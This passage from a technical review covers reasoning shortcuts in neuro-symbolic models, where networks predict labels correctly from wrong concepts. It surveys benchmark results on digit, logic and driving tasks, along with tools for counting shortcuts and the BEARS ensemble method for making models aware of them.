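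In BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The two failures are puzzling because each round fixes a new output, so the algorithm should finish within eight rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, and it was allowed 100. An encoding or implementation problem seems a more likely cause than the NP-hardness of minimal repair, to which Takemura and colleagues connect the SDD-OIA failure. That hardness result concerns finding the smallest repair, and the greedy algorithm only has to find one that works.

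The theory's main limit is its restriction to bijections, which requires as many outputs as concepts and excludes every collapse. MNIST-Half passes the check for bijections even though two collapses also fit its labels. Takemura and colleagues argue that the restriction loses nothing because a task with only one valid mapping has no collapses, but this holds only if the search covered all mappings. The solver can search without the restriction, which is the appropriate setting for anyone who wants a guarantee for an ordinary network.

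### Symmetries of the rules

The rotation in the three-output example is a symmetry, which Takemura and colleagues define as a permutation of the concept values that applies to all outputs at once and always keeps a valid mapping valid. Shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry can then count as the same failure.

Xu (2026) argues in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this definition does not fit four of the eight benchmarks, because it assumes that all outputs take their values from one shared set. In CLE4EVR, each of two objects has one of two colours, one of three shapes, one of two materials and one of three sizes. A single permutation of all these values would have to treat a colour and a shape as the same kind of thing.

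Xu gave each concept its own permutation and compared the results with those of the original definition on CLE4EVR's rule, which requires the objects to match in colour, shape and material. There are 2 · 3 · 2 = 12 matching combinations, which form 66 pairs. With separate permutations, symmetries connect all 12 combinations and so explain every pair. To make the original definition fit, Xu numbered the values of each property and padded the shorter lists. The 12 combinations then fell into six groups of two, which left 60 of the 66 pairs (90.91 per cent) unexplained. Listing the shapes in a different order changed which values counted as interchangeable, although the rule was the same.

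The criticism holds for the definition, but the 90.91 per cent comes from Xu's padding, not from a result that Takemura and colleagues published. Xu does not dispute their counts. Another translation, which marks each value with its type, also leaves no pair unexplained on the properties the rule mentions.

The network determines which permutations make sense. Separate networks for two digits can rename their outputs independently, while a shared network must rename both the same way. For example, 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 both equal 4. A shared renaming maps equal digits to equal digits, so it cannot turn (2, 2) into (1, 3), but two independent renamings can. Thirteen labels in digit addition and multiplication allow both equal and unequal pairs: the even sums from 2 to 16, and the products 0, 4, 9, 16 and 36. For these labels, a shared network could make errors that no shared renaming explains.

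Xu looked for such errors in models trained on sums and products of MNIST digits, with ten runs per task. In 94 cases, a model misread the digits but got the label right. All 94 occurred where the product was 0, and none occurred at the other twelve labels. Xu therefore distinguishes between what the symmetry of the rules permits, what the architecture can realise and what optimisation selects.

The errors occur where they do because, if one digit is a 0, the network can misread the other as anything and the product is still 0. At any other product, and at every sum, a single misreading changes the label. The zero case is why products fail the 1-unambiguity test of Wang and colleagues. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors moved with it. If each model had misread digits independently at its own error rates, there would have been 6.2 such cases per run. There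 were 9.4, so training produced more of them than chance would. Still, these are occasional errors on individual images, and the counting formula covers consistent remappings.

In another experiment, models trained on CLE4EVR's rule made 20,223 errors that preserved the label. Separate permutations necessarily explained every one, because these symmetries connect all the matching combinations.

Checking for symmetries also misses the simplest shortcut in the driving task, in which a network swaps pedestrians and red lights but still chooses the right action every time. Xu's permutations change the values of a concept but never exchange one concept with another. For binary concepts, this means flipping some of them between yes and no. Any such flip turns one of the three "stop" scenes into the scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, whose label is "go". The rule therefore has no value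 symmetry except leaving everything unchanged, which shows that a task can lack value symmetries and still have shortcuts.

### What the results assume

| Result | Data | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, unlimited risk | any distribution | can learn any map | some label in the data fits several combinations |
| Wang and colleagues, shared classifier | independent parts from one distribution | one classifier for all parts | equal parts with different values give different labels |
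| He and Li | every possible combination has at least probability κ | already groups images by concept | together with the data, allow only one naming |
| Takemura and colleagues | enter only through the constraints | each output stands for one concept, and no two share one | explicit constraints that a solver can search |
| Xu | not needed for the symmetries | sharing determines which renamings are possible | the set of valid combinations is known |

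All five rely on correct rules. Only Wang and colleagues, and He and Li, prove that enough labelled examples lead to correct concepts, and both proofs need a network that treats images of the same concept alike. For separate digit images, a shared classifier largely meets this requirement by design. A dashcam frame shows the pedestrian and the traffic light together, so sharing one classifier between parts of the input does not help. He and Li's theorem would need a network that already separates the two, and checking that it does requires images with annotated concepts.

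## What trained models do

Counting shows which wrong mappings fit the labels, but not whether training finds them. The experiments on exhaustive digit addition already showed that networks that process both images together do not always learn the correct concepts, although gradient descent could in principle reach them every time. Other experiments used networks that process each image on its own but left out some digit pairs, or used scenes whose objects are harder to separate.

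### Early sightings

Researchers observed reasoning shortcuts before the problem had a name. In their 2026 survey, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues trace the first observations to the 2018 paper that introduced DeepProbLog. An extractor trained only on sums can collapse and assign only a few digit values to all the images. The DeepProbLog developers later added an entropy term to the loss to reward the network for using all values equally often.

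SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, had appeared to solve Sudoku puzzles from images of handwritten digits. In 2020, *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, by Chang and colleagues, showed that the training data had leaked the digit labels, because the target output included the identity of every digit printed in the puzzle. Without those labels, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles. This failure is not a reasoning shortcut by the later definition, since the answers were wrong as well as the symbols. But it showed that a system can easily seem to have learned symbols from final answers when the data had supplied them directly.

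### Digit tasks

In 2023, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST-EvenOdd, the version of digit addition that uses 16 of the 100 digit pairs. Even when a network reads one digit at a time, 36 ways of reading the digits fit all the sums. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 out of 100 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits, and the Semantic Loss scored almost the same. Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so these networks were misreading the digits systematically.

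The researchers also published confusion matrices, tables that show how often the network reads each true digit as each possible digit. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits. Of the 36 readings that fit the sums, just two are this economical. One of them is:

| True digits | Network's reading |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 7, 8 | 5 |
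| 4, 9 | 7 |

All eight sums in the training data still come out right. For example, 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5, which is 12. Both three-digit readings get every digit wrong, which matches the near-zero concept scores. Half of the 36 readings use six digits or more, so a random choice would rarely produce such an extreme collapse. The likelihood doesn't favour it either, because all 36 readings reach the same maximum. The preference must come from the network and the way gradient descent trains it. (This applies only to runs that fitted all the sums, which not every DeepProbLog run did.)

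The results differed slightly for the Semantic Loss, where a separate part of the network predicts the label and the predicted digits did not always add up to it.

A smaller task, MNIST-AddMul, has only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The researchers trained models on the sums or products of these pairs. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with the label score first and the digit score second.

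| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

Only one wrong reading of the digits still gives the correct sums of 1, 2 and 4. It swaps 0 and 1, reads 2 as 1 and reads 3 as 4, so all four digits are wrong. Models trained with the Semantic Loss learned this reading in practically every run. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also misread the digits, and their label scores of about two thirds are consistent with getting two of the three sums right.

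When the labels are products, the pair 1 and 3 forces the network to read these two digits as 1 and 3 in some order. The 0 must then be read as 0, but the 2 can be read as any digit because it only occurs next to a 0. The confusion matrices show the resulting errors. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read the 2 correctly, and DeepProbLog read only the 0 correctly. A model can therefore have a digit score near 80 and still always misread one digit.

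Looking for disagreement between training runs doesn't always reveal shortcuts. On the sums, the digit scores barely varied between runs because all the runs were equally wrong.

### Real driving scenes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested the same question on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. They trained a network to predict the 21 concepts from a pretrained object detector's features, then used DeepProbLog's rules to compute the label from those concepts. They compared this model with two that learned from concept annotations. The first used the same rules, but its concept extractor was trained on the annotations and then frozen. The second, CBM-AUC, was a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and then computes the label with a learned layer instead of fixed rules.

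| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Extractor trained on concept annotations, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The annotated models reached only about 60 on the concepts, so 60 is a more realistic standard than 100. With label supervision alone, the score was about 21 points lower than that. Over ten runs, DeepProbLog's standard deviation was 6.2 for the concept score and 0.1 for the action score. Different runs learned noticeably different concepts but chose actions equally well, which is typical of underspecification.

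For some actions, the confusion matrices show that DeepProbLog mapped every true combination of concepts to a single predicted combination. The same kind of collapse occurred in the digit tasks, but here it involved real images and rules for a safety-critical task.

If the rules and data are correct, an extractor with the right concepts should predict the actions at least as well as any other, but the frozen extractor scored almost seven points lower on the actions than the model with the worse concepts. This is partly because its concepts were far from perfect, and the annotations are another likely cause. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports frames in which pedestrians cross the road but the annotation for pedestrians is negative, because the car had stopped for a red light. The annotation records the reason for the action, so a detector that correctly reports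 the pedestrian is marked wrong. In other frames a rider has already left the road but the annotation remains, and some frames are labeled both "move forward" and "stop". The concept score on BDD-OIA therefore reflects both wrong concepts and questionable annotations, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### When a new task damages old concepts

A reasoning shortcut can reduce accuracy when the model has to learn another task, even though it does not reduce accuracy on the task that produced it. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues studied this in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and cannot keep all the earlier data. Neural networks tend to forget old tasks in this setting. The usual remedy is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Dark Experience Replay, one of the stronger replay methods, also stores the old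 model's outputs on these examples and trains the new model to reproduce them.

The researchers first used a sequence of nine digit-addition tasks designed to have no shortcuts, each with two of the possible sums. DeepProbLog with Dark Experience Replay and no concept annotations ended with 68 per cent of the labels and 81 per cent of the digits right, averaged over all nine tasks. A concept-bottleneck model with the same replay method got 19 per cent of the labels and 53 per cent of the digits right, although it had concept annotations for 10 per cent of the examples. The rules helped a great deal, since they cannot be forgotten, unlike the bottleneck model's learned top layer.

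The other two benchmarks do allow shortcuts. In MNAdd-Shortcut, the model receives four sums of even digits and then all sums of odd digits. In CLE4EVR, each image shows two objects, and the model must predict whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five CLE4EVR tasks has two colours and two shapes that appear in no other task.

The researchers also proposed a method of their own, COOL, which rehearses concepts as well as labels. It stores the old model's concept probabilities q for each replayed example and adds the penalty

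α · KL(p(c | x) ‖ q) − β · log p(y | x; K),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α and β are weights. The first term grows when the new model's concepts drift away from the stored ones, and the second asks for the right label. A theorem motivates this. If the old model did well on the old tasks and the new model's concepts stay close to the old ones, the new model's loss on those tasks stays low as well, whatever the rules of each task are. The theorem protects the old concepts but doesn't make them correct, so COOL also uses a small number of concept annotations.

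The table shows accuracy in per cent after the last task. "New combinations" are test images with combinations of digits or objects that did not appear in any training task.

| Benchmark and method | Examples with concept annotations | Labels | Concepts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut, Dark Experience Replay | none | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, Dark Experience Replay | 1% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
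| MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL | none | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL | 1% | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| CLE4EVR, Dark Experience Replay | none | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| CLE4EVR, Dark Experience Replay | 1% | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| CLE4EVR, COOL | none | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| CLE4EVR, COOL | 1% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

Without annotations, both methods failed on new combinations. COOL did no better than ordinary replay, because it was faithfully preserving wrong concepts.

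With annotations for 1 per cent of the examples, ordinary replay got 49 per cent of the concepts right on the two-task benchmark and 19 per cent on the five-task benchmark. These figures are close to one half and one fifth, as expected if the model had the right concepts for one task and had lost the others. According to Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, the model learns good concepts for the current task from the annotations, but training on the next task corrupts them, because replaying old labels does not prevent the model from reaching those labels with different concepts.

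Collapsed concepts explain the accuracy of about 25 per cent on new CLE4EVR combinations. The two objects in every test image differ in both colour and shape. A model that has collapsed ten colours into two and ten shapes into two will assign the objects different colours about half the time and different shapes about half the time, so it will get both right in about a quarter of the images. COOL's 91 per cent calls for some caution, because a model that always answered "neither" would score 100 per cent on this test. However, COOL is unlikely to be doing this, since its accuracy on the ordinary labels and on the concepts is also high.

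COOL needed only about 30 annotated examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects. On MNAdd-Shortcut, however, its label accuracy was eight points below that of ordinary replay, and the gap remained when the share of annotated examples rose to 10 per cent. A team that compared the two methods only by label accuracy on the familiar tasks would have picked ordinary replay, which learned worse concepts.

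Models trained on both digit tasks at once often learned the same shortcut, in which the network reads every even digit as an odd one, so forgetting was not the original cause of the wrong digits. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues attribute this particular shortcut to the resemblance between handwritten 4s and 9s. Once the network reads 4 as 9, the four sums determine how it reads the other digits.

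### rsbench: five kinds of model on the same tasks

By 2024, tasks with known shortcuts were scattered across papers that used different models and measures. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected them in rsbench, the suite whose constraints Takemura and colleagues later checked with a solver. It has eight tasks of three kinds:

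- **Arithmetic.** MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd are restricted forms of digit addition. MNMath asks for the results of a system of equations over digit images.
- **Logic.** MNLogic asks whether a row of handwritten bits satisfies a random logical formula. Kand-Logic shows several pictures of coloured shapes and asks whether they follow a common pattern, such as each having exactly two shapes of the same colour. CLE4EVR is the task about pairs of objects, with configurable rules.
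- **Driving.** BDD-OIA has real images. SDD-OIA imitates it with computer-generated 3D street scenes.

SDD-OIA was designed to let researchers choose what appears in each scene, which they cannot do with BDD-OIA. Its generator picks an action, then a combination of concepts that leads to that action, and then renders the scene. Researchers can therefore decide which combinations the training data contain and build test sets with new rules. The suite also includes a program that counts a task's shortcuts before any training.

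In addition to label and concept scores, rsbench measures collapse as 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept values in the test data and p is the number of values the model predicts at least once. A model that predicts only three of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.7.

The researchers trained five kinds of model, ten times each: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, a concept-bottleneck model with a few concept annotations, an ordinary neural network, and a network that starts from the features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The last two have no explicit concepts, so the researchers used TCAV, a method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activity. TCAV adds noise, so comparisons between these two models and the other three are rough. Each cell gives the label score, the concept score and the collapse, in that order, all out of 100.

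| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 / 61 | 87 / 25 / 69 | 80 / 49 / 86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 / 70 | 77 / 35 / 0 | 82 / 46 / 81 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 89 / 44 / 9 | 36 / 59 / 0 | 60 / 61 / 68 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 / 29 | 72 / 33 / 17 | 93 / 44 / 43 |
| Network with CLIP features | 62 / 4 / 48 | 99 / 32 / 0 | 90 / 43 / 23 |

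No model scored above 61 on concepts in any task. The bottleneck model scored highest on concepts in every task because of its annotations, but it scored lowest on labels in the two harder tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its final layer being linear and too simple for the rules. The network with CLIP features predicted the Kand-Logic labels almost perfectly despite a concept score of 32. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which use explicit rules, did not learn better concepts than networks without rules, at least as measured by TCAV.

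Collapse is a sign of a shortcut, but models can also get concepts wrong without it, so the collapse figures need to be read together with the concept scores. On Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse but still got most concepts wrong. They used every shape and colour, often in the wrong places.

The suite's most direct test of the practical damage keeps the concepts of SDD-OIA but changes the rules to those for an ambulance in an emergency, which may pass a red light. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. These two designs give the cleanest comparison because one can replace their rules and keep the extractor. The ordinary network's score fell furthest, from 93 to 47, but it has no rules to replace, so its result is weaker evidence about concepts.

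DeepProbLog lost almost twice as many points as Logic Tensor Networks, although its concept score was slightly higher. An average over all concepts is evidently a poor guide to how a model will perform under a particular new rule. How many points a model loses depends on whether the new rule distinguishes between the concepts that the model confuses.

### Later baselines

Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained the standard designs again in 2025 to compare them with their own method. Their results on MNIST-EvenOdd agree closely with the earlier ones. "Labels" here means plain accuracy in per cent.

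| Model | Labels | Concepts (F1) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 4 | 67 |
| Semantic Loss | 99 | 4 | 68 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 61 | 5 | 79 |

Every reading that fits all the sums uses at least three digits, so a model with a perfect fit cannot have a collapse above 70 per cent. Logic Tensor Networks averaged 79 per cent, so many of their runs must have used fewer than three digits and got some sums wrong. Their label accuracy of 61 per cent confirms this. By the strict definition, these runs are cases of poor training rather than shortcuts. The Semantic Loss gives much better evidence of shortcuts, because it fits nearly all the labels with a collapse close to the limit.

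On Kand-Logic, all three designs had concept scores between 20 and 25, even though the baselines used a more restricted architecture, in which an object detector cut out each shape and separate networks identified shape and colour. This kind of separation removes every shortcut from ordinary digit addition, but it was not enough for Kand-Logic. The collapse of Logic Tensor Networks was 64 per cent, compared with 0 in the rsbench experiments, so these measurements depend heavily on the extractor and the training set-up.

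The difference is greatest on BDD-OIA. DeepProbLog's concept score was 39.4 in the 2023 study and 8 in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's (standard deviation 13 over ten runs). The 2023 study used one network for all 21 concepts, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia used a separate network for each. Because the scores come from different models, they do not show that results have got worse.

They also reported a concept accuracy of 62 per cent, but the F1 score of 8 per cent is more informative because most concepts in BDD-OIA are rare. A person counts as an obstacle in 116 of 16,080 training frames, and the average concept is present in about 12 per cent of frames. A model that marked every concept absent would therefore be about 88 per cent accurate. The F1 score gives no credit for correctly marking a concept absent.

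### Swapped symbols in reinforcement learning

The same effect occurs when the feedback is a reward instead of a label. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks which events have happened and rewards the agent accordingly, for example after it has visited both a mine and a workshop. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues (2024) gave the agent such an automaton and used the rewards to train a network to match images to events.

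If the agent may visit the mine and the workshop in either order, the automaton treats the two events alike. A network that swaps them still predicts every reward correctly, and the agent learns the task just as well. As in the driving examples, success on the task therefore does not reveal the swap. If somebody reuses the network for a task in which the mine has to come first, the automaton registers the visits in the wrong order and rewards the agent for visiting the workshop first.

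### How common are shortcuts outside the laboratory?

The experiments show that models readily learn shortcuts under standard training, in some tasks almost every time. They do not show how often this happens in real-world applications, which Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues say in their survey is difficult to gauge. The survey concludes only that shortcuts occur naturally in the field's benchmarks.

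Even that conclusion depends on which benchmarks researchers chose. The tasks in rsbench were chosen because they provably allow shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd leaves out 84 of the 100 digit pairs, and the default rule of CLE4EVR was written to induce shortcuts. Results are much better on ordinary digit addition if the network reads each image separately. On the shortcut-free sequence of sums, DeepProbLog identified 99 per cent of the digits correctly when trained on all the tasks together.

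How researchers select models also matters. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate for the best label scores on a validation set, as is usual in the field. Nothing in this procedure favors settings that produce good concepts over settings that produce bad ones. Most developers would tune their models the same way, so the experiments are realistic in this respect.

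BDD-OIA is the only one of these tasks that uses photographs of real scenes, and its annotations are unreliable. Properly estimating how often deployed predictors learn shortcuts would require a sample of those predictors and reliable annotations of their concepts. Developers use label supervision because they lack such annotations, so the systems most at risk of learning shortcuts are also the hardest to check.

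### What wrong concepts cost

The costs of a shortcut fall on people who use the concepts themselves, in explanations or in proofs.

A neuro-symbolic predictor explains a label by listing the concepts it found and the rule it applied to them. With the three-digit reading from the EvenOdd task, the explanation for an image of a 4 and an 8 is that the digits are 7 and 5, which add up to 12. The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but both digits are wrong. Almost every explanation from the Semantic Loss models would be wrong in this way, although 99 per cent of their answers were correct. Handwritten digits are easy to check by eye, but checking a driving model's concepts means going back to the recording, which people are less likely to do when the car has behaved correctly.

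Explanations are also supposed to help people correct a model. An engineer who sees too many false reports of red lights may not fix them by adding more pictures of traffic lights to the training data, because pedestrians trigger the red-light concept.

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a certain property for all inputs, not just those in a test set. But some properties cannot be stated in terms of pixels, such as the survey's example that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Neuro-symbolic verification therefore uses a trained network to define what counts as a pedestrian. The property becomes that, for every image x, the vehicle stops if the network classifies x as containing a pedestrian.

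Suppose the network has collapsed the concepts and outputs "red light only" whenever there is any reason to stop. If engineers use this network to verify that a different vehicle's controller stops for pedestrians, the proof will succeed even if the controller never brakes for people, because the network never outputs "pedestrian" and the property holds trivially. If the network had instead swapped the two concepts, the engineers would prove that the vehicle stops at red lights but certify that it stops for pedestrians.

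Checking the original DeepProbLog predictor against its own rules doesn't show whether it learned the right concepts. Its labels always obey the rules, so it predicts "stop" whenever the extractor is certain there is a pedestrian. This holds for any extractor, even one that reports pedestrians at random. A proof that the model stops for pedestrians is therefore correct about the symbols, but it applies to real roads only to the extent that the "pedestrian" concept responds to pedestrians.

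## How shortcuts can be detected, and whether a model can signal them

Developers can't detect a reasoning shortcut from label accuracy or from a formal proof about the symbols, so they need other checks. They can run the earliest one before training.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The rsbench suite includes countrss, a tool that automates the count of valid mappings for tasks too large to work out by hand. Bortolotti and colleagues based it on the fact that a deterministic remapping can take the form of a table of zeros and ones. Each row is a value of a true concept, and each column is a value of a learned concept. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues give this table for the swap of red lights and pedestrians:

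| True value | Reported: red light | Reported: no red light | Reported: pedestrian | Reported: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

countrss treats every entry as an unknown that is either 0 or 1. It then writes a logical formula with two kinds of conditions. The table must describe a proper mapping, and for every combination in the training data, the reported concepts must lead to the right label. Each solution of the formula is one mapping that fits the labels, so a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, can do the rest.

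For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter. It adds random conditions that divide the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one small group, and multiplies that count by the number of groups. The result is within a chosen margin of the exact count with a chosen probability.

The tool needs the concepts and their possible values, the rules, and the combinations of true concepts that occur in the training data. It doesn't need images or a trained network. The combinations can be hard to supply when the training data has labels but no concept annotations. Developers then have to infer them from how the data were collected.

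Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two rules for three bits. They paired each learned bit with a different true bit, which it can copy, flip or ignore by always being 0 or always being 1. With 6 possible pairings and 4 options for each bit, there are 6 · 4³ = 384 candidate mappings. The table shows how many of them fit the labels, including the intended one.

| Training data | AND of three bits | XOR of three bits |
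|---|---|---|
| one example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |
| one example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

With complete data, AND allows only the six ways of ordering the bits. XOR also allows flipping any two of them, which multiplies the count by four.

An unrestricted network has 65,536 valid mappings for the same XOR task. The count from countrss is much lower because it includes only mappings in which each learned concept depends on a single true concept, as if the network processed every object separately. This restriction keeps the formula small. For 21 binary concepts, the table has 42 · 42 = 1,764 entries. Without the restriction, the formula would need 21 outputs for each of two million combinations, or about 44 million unknowns, and Marconato and colleagues say that such encodings are far beyond current solvers.

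The assumption also hides shortcuts. In the small driving task without the green light, the swap is the only one of the 26 shortcuts in which each learned concept depends on a single true concept. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network really keeps the objects apart. (The solver-based check by Takemura and colleagues answers the simpler question of whether any shortcut exists.)

### Checking a trained model against annotations

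If some test images have concept annotations, developers can measure concept accuracy. A confusion matrix, with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one, also shows which values the model confuses. If the model swaps two values, each value's entries appear in the other's column. If it collapses several values into one, their entries all appear in the same column, leaving other columns empty.

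The collapse score is the share of empty columns, so it misses every shortcut that uses all the values. In one rsbench experiment, the label was the XOR of four handwritten bits, and each bit had its own network. DeepProbLog got 99 per cent of the labels right but only 51 per cent of the bits, and its collapse score was 0.01. Flipping any even number of bits preserves the label, and a network that flips its bit still outputs both values. Bit accuracy varied by only six percentage points across the five runs, which suggests that most runs flipped two of the four bits. A mixture of fully correct and fully flipped runs could have the same average, but the spread would be much larger.

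The score can be low even when a model has collapsed, because a column counts as used if it contains a single prediction. On an arithmetic task from the same suite, DeepProbLog had a digit accuracy of 11 per cent and an F1 score of 3 out of 100. A model that always reported the same digit would have an accuracy of about 10 per cent and an F1 score of about 2. Yet the collapse score was again 0.01, probably because the model occasionally reported each of the other digits.

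### Comparing several models

Developers without concept annotations can train several models to high label accuracy and compare the concepts they predict. Suppose two models both reach the maximum likelihood, but one predicts a red light where the other predicts a pedestrian. At least one of them must have the concept wrong, even though it predicts every label correctly. The disagreement proves that the labels don't determine the concepts.

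Agreement between models does not prove that they learned the right concepts. On the MNIST-AddMul sums, nearly all the Semantic Loss models learned the same shortcut. In practice, models also fall slightly short of the maximum likelihood, so an occasional disagreement may be an ordinary error.

Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement by averaging the models' concept probabilities and taking the entropy of the average,

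H((1/r) Σ_j p_j(C | x)),

where r is the number of models. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If two models are certain of the same combination, it is 0. If they are certain of different ones, the average is 0.5 for each and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

### What an aware model would report

A single model could give the same warning if its confidence reflected which concepts the labels determine. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* calls this shortcut awareness and sets three requirements. The model should be accurate and confident about concepts that shortcuts do not affect, but have low confidence in the others. It should still predict the labels accurately, and it should not need expensive concept annotations.

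Awareness of shortcuts lets users see which concepts not to rely on, but it does not correct those concepts. A model that gives "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability whenever it has to stop distinguishes them no better than one that always predicts a red light, but its probabilities show users that it is uncertain.

In the driving example, whether the car stops does not depend on the green light, so the labels contain no information about it and an aware model should be unsure about green lights. The usual illustration, in the BEARS paper and the survey, does not quite fit this rule, because it describes a model that is unsure about pedestrians and red lights but certain about green lights.

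The formal objective in the BEARS paper is to find the model with the highest entropy H(C | G), where G stands for the true concepts, among all models with the best label likelihood. Because this entropy averages over all images of the same scene, the extractor that reports a pedestrian by day and a red light by night scores well, although it is certain about each image. The practical method instead raises the entropy on individual images.

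### Why independent concepts get in the way

Many predictors cannot express the right kind of uncertainty. In the earlier example of the XOR of two bits, a network that reads each bit separately may flip both. For an input that shows (1, 0), an aware model should therefore assign probability 0.5 to each of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In this distribution, each bit is 1 with probability 0.5. A model that treats the concepts as independent stores only these two numbers and multiplies them:

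| Combination | XOR | Ideal probability | Probability under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the probability is now on combinations with the wrong label. If the bits are 1 with probabilities a and b, the correct label has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This is an average of 1 − b and b with weights a and 1 − a, so it can equal 1 only if one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1. An independent model therefore has to be certain of both bits to give the correct label probability 1.

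van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved a general version. A model with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations, and so it cannot be aware of the shortcuts that involve them. Some researchers had doubted that the assumption does much harm in practice. Marconato and colleagues summarise the theorem as ruling out awareness for most inference layers.

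An independent model can still express some uncertainty. It can safely split probability between two combinations that have the same label and differ in just one concept, such as "red light only" and "both". If the two differ in several concepts, the model also gives positive probability to every combination that mixes their values, including any with a different label.

In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) used a loss proposed by van Krieken and colleagues to push an independent model towards the ideal of equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. On an XOR task, the model gave every bit a probability of 0.5, and its label accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Its concept calibration still looked excellent, because a model that is 50 per cent sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration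 figures are therefore of little use without label accuracy.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

BEARS avoids the obstacle by combining several concept extractors, each of which may treat the concepts as independent.

1. The first network trains on the labels in the usual way, with a small reward for spreading its concept probabilities.
2. A second network starts from new random weights. It also has to predict the labels, but gets an additional reward for concepts that differ from those of the first network.
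3. Further networks follow in the same way, each with a reward for differing from the average of the ensemble so far.
4. At test time, the method averages the concept probabilities of all the networks, usually five to ten.

The objective that network t maximises on each example is

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄_t(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x)),

where p̄_t is the average of the first t networks, including the new one, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The KL term cannot exceed log t, because the average always contains a share of the new network's own distribution. The reward for disagreement is therefore limited.

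In the XOR example, one network might be certain of (1, 0) and another of (0, 1). Their average assigns probability 0.5 to each pair and 0 to (1, 1), which a single network that treats the concepts as independent could not do. The ensemble still predicts the correct label because each network does. In theory, the ensemble may need as many networks as there are valid mappings, but two can be enough if they disagree about the concepts affected by the shortcuts.

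The experiments measured expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the differences. A model that is always 95 per cent confident but right only 25 per cent of the time has an error of 0.70. These are the results for digits on MNIST-Half, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Training sums | Training sums, with bears | New sums | New sums, with bears |
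|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

An ordinary ensemble, without the reward for different concepts, reduced DeepProbLog's errors only to 0.64 and 0.77. However, bears made DeepProbLog's labels on the training sums slightly less well calibrated, raising their calibration error from 0.02 to 0.09.

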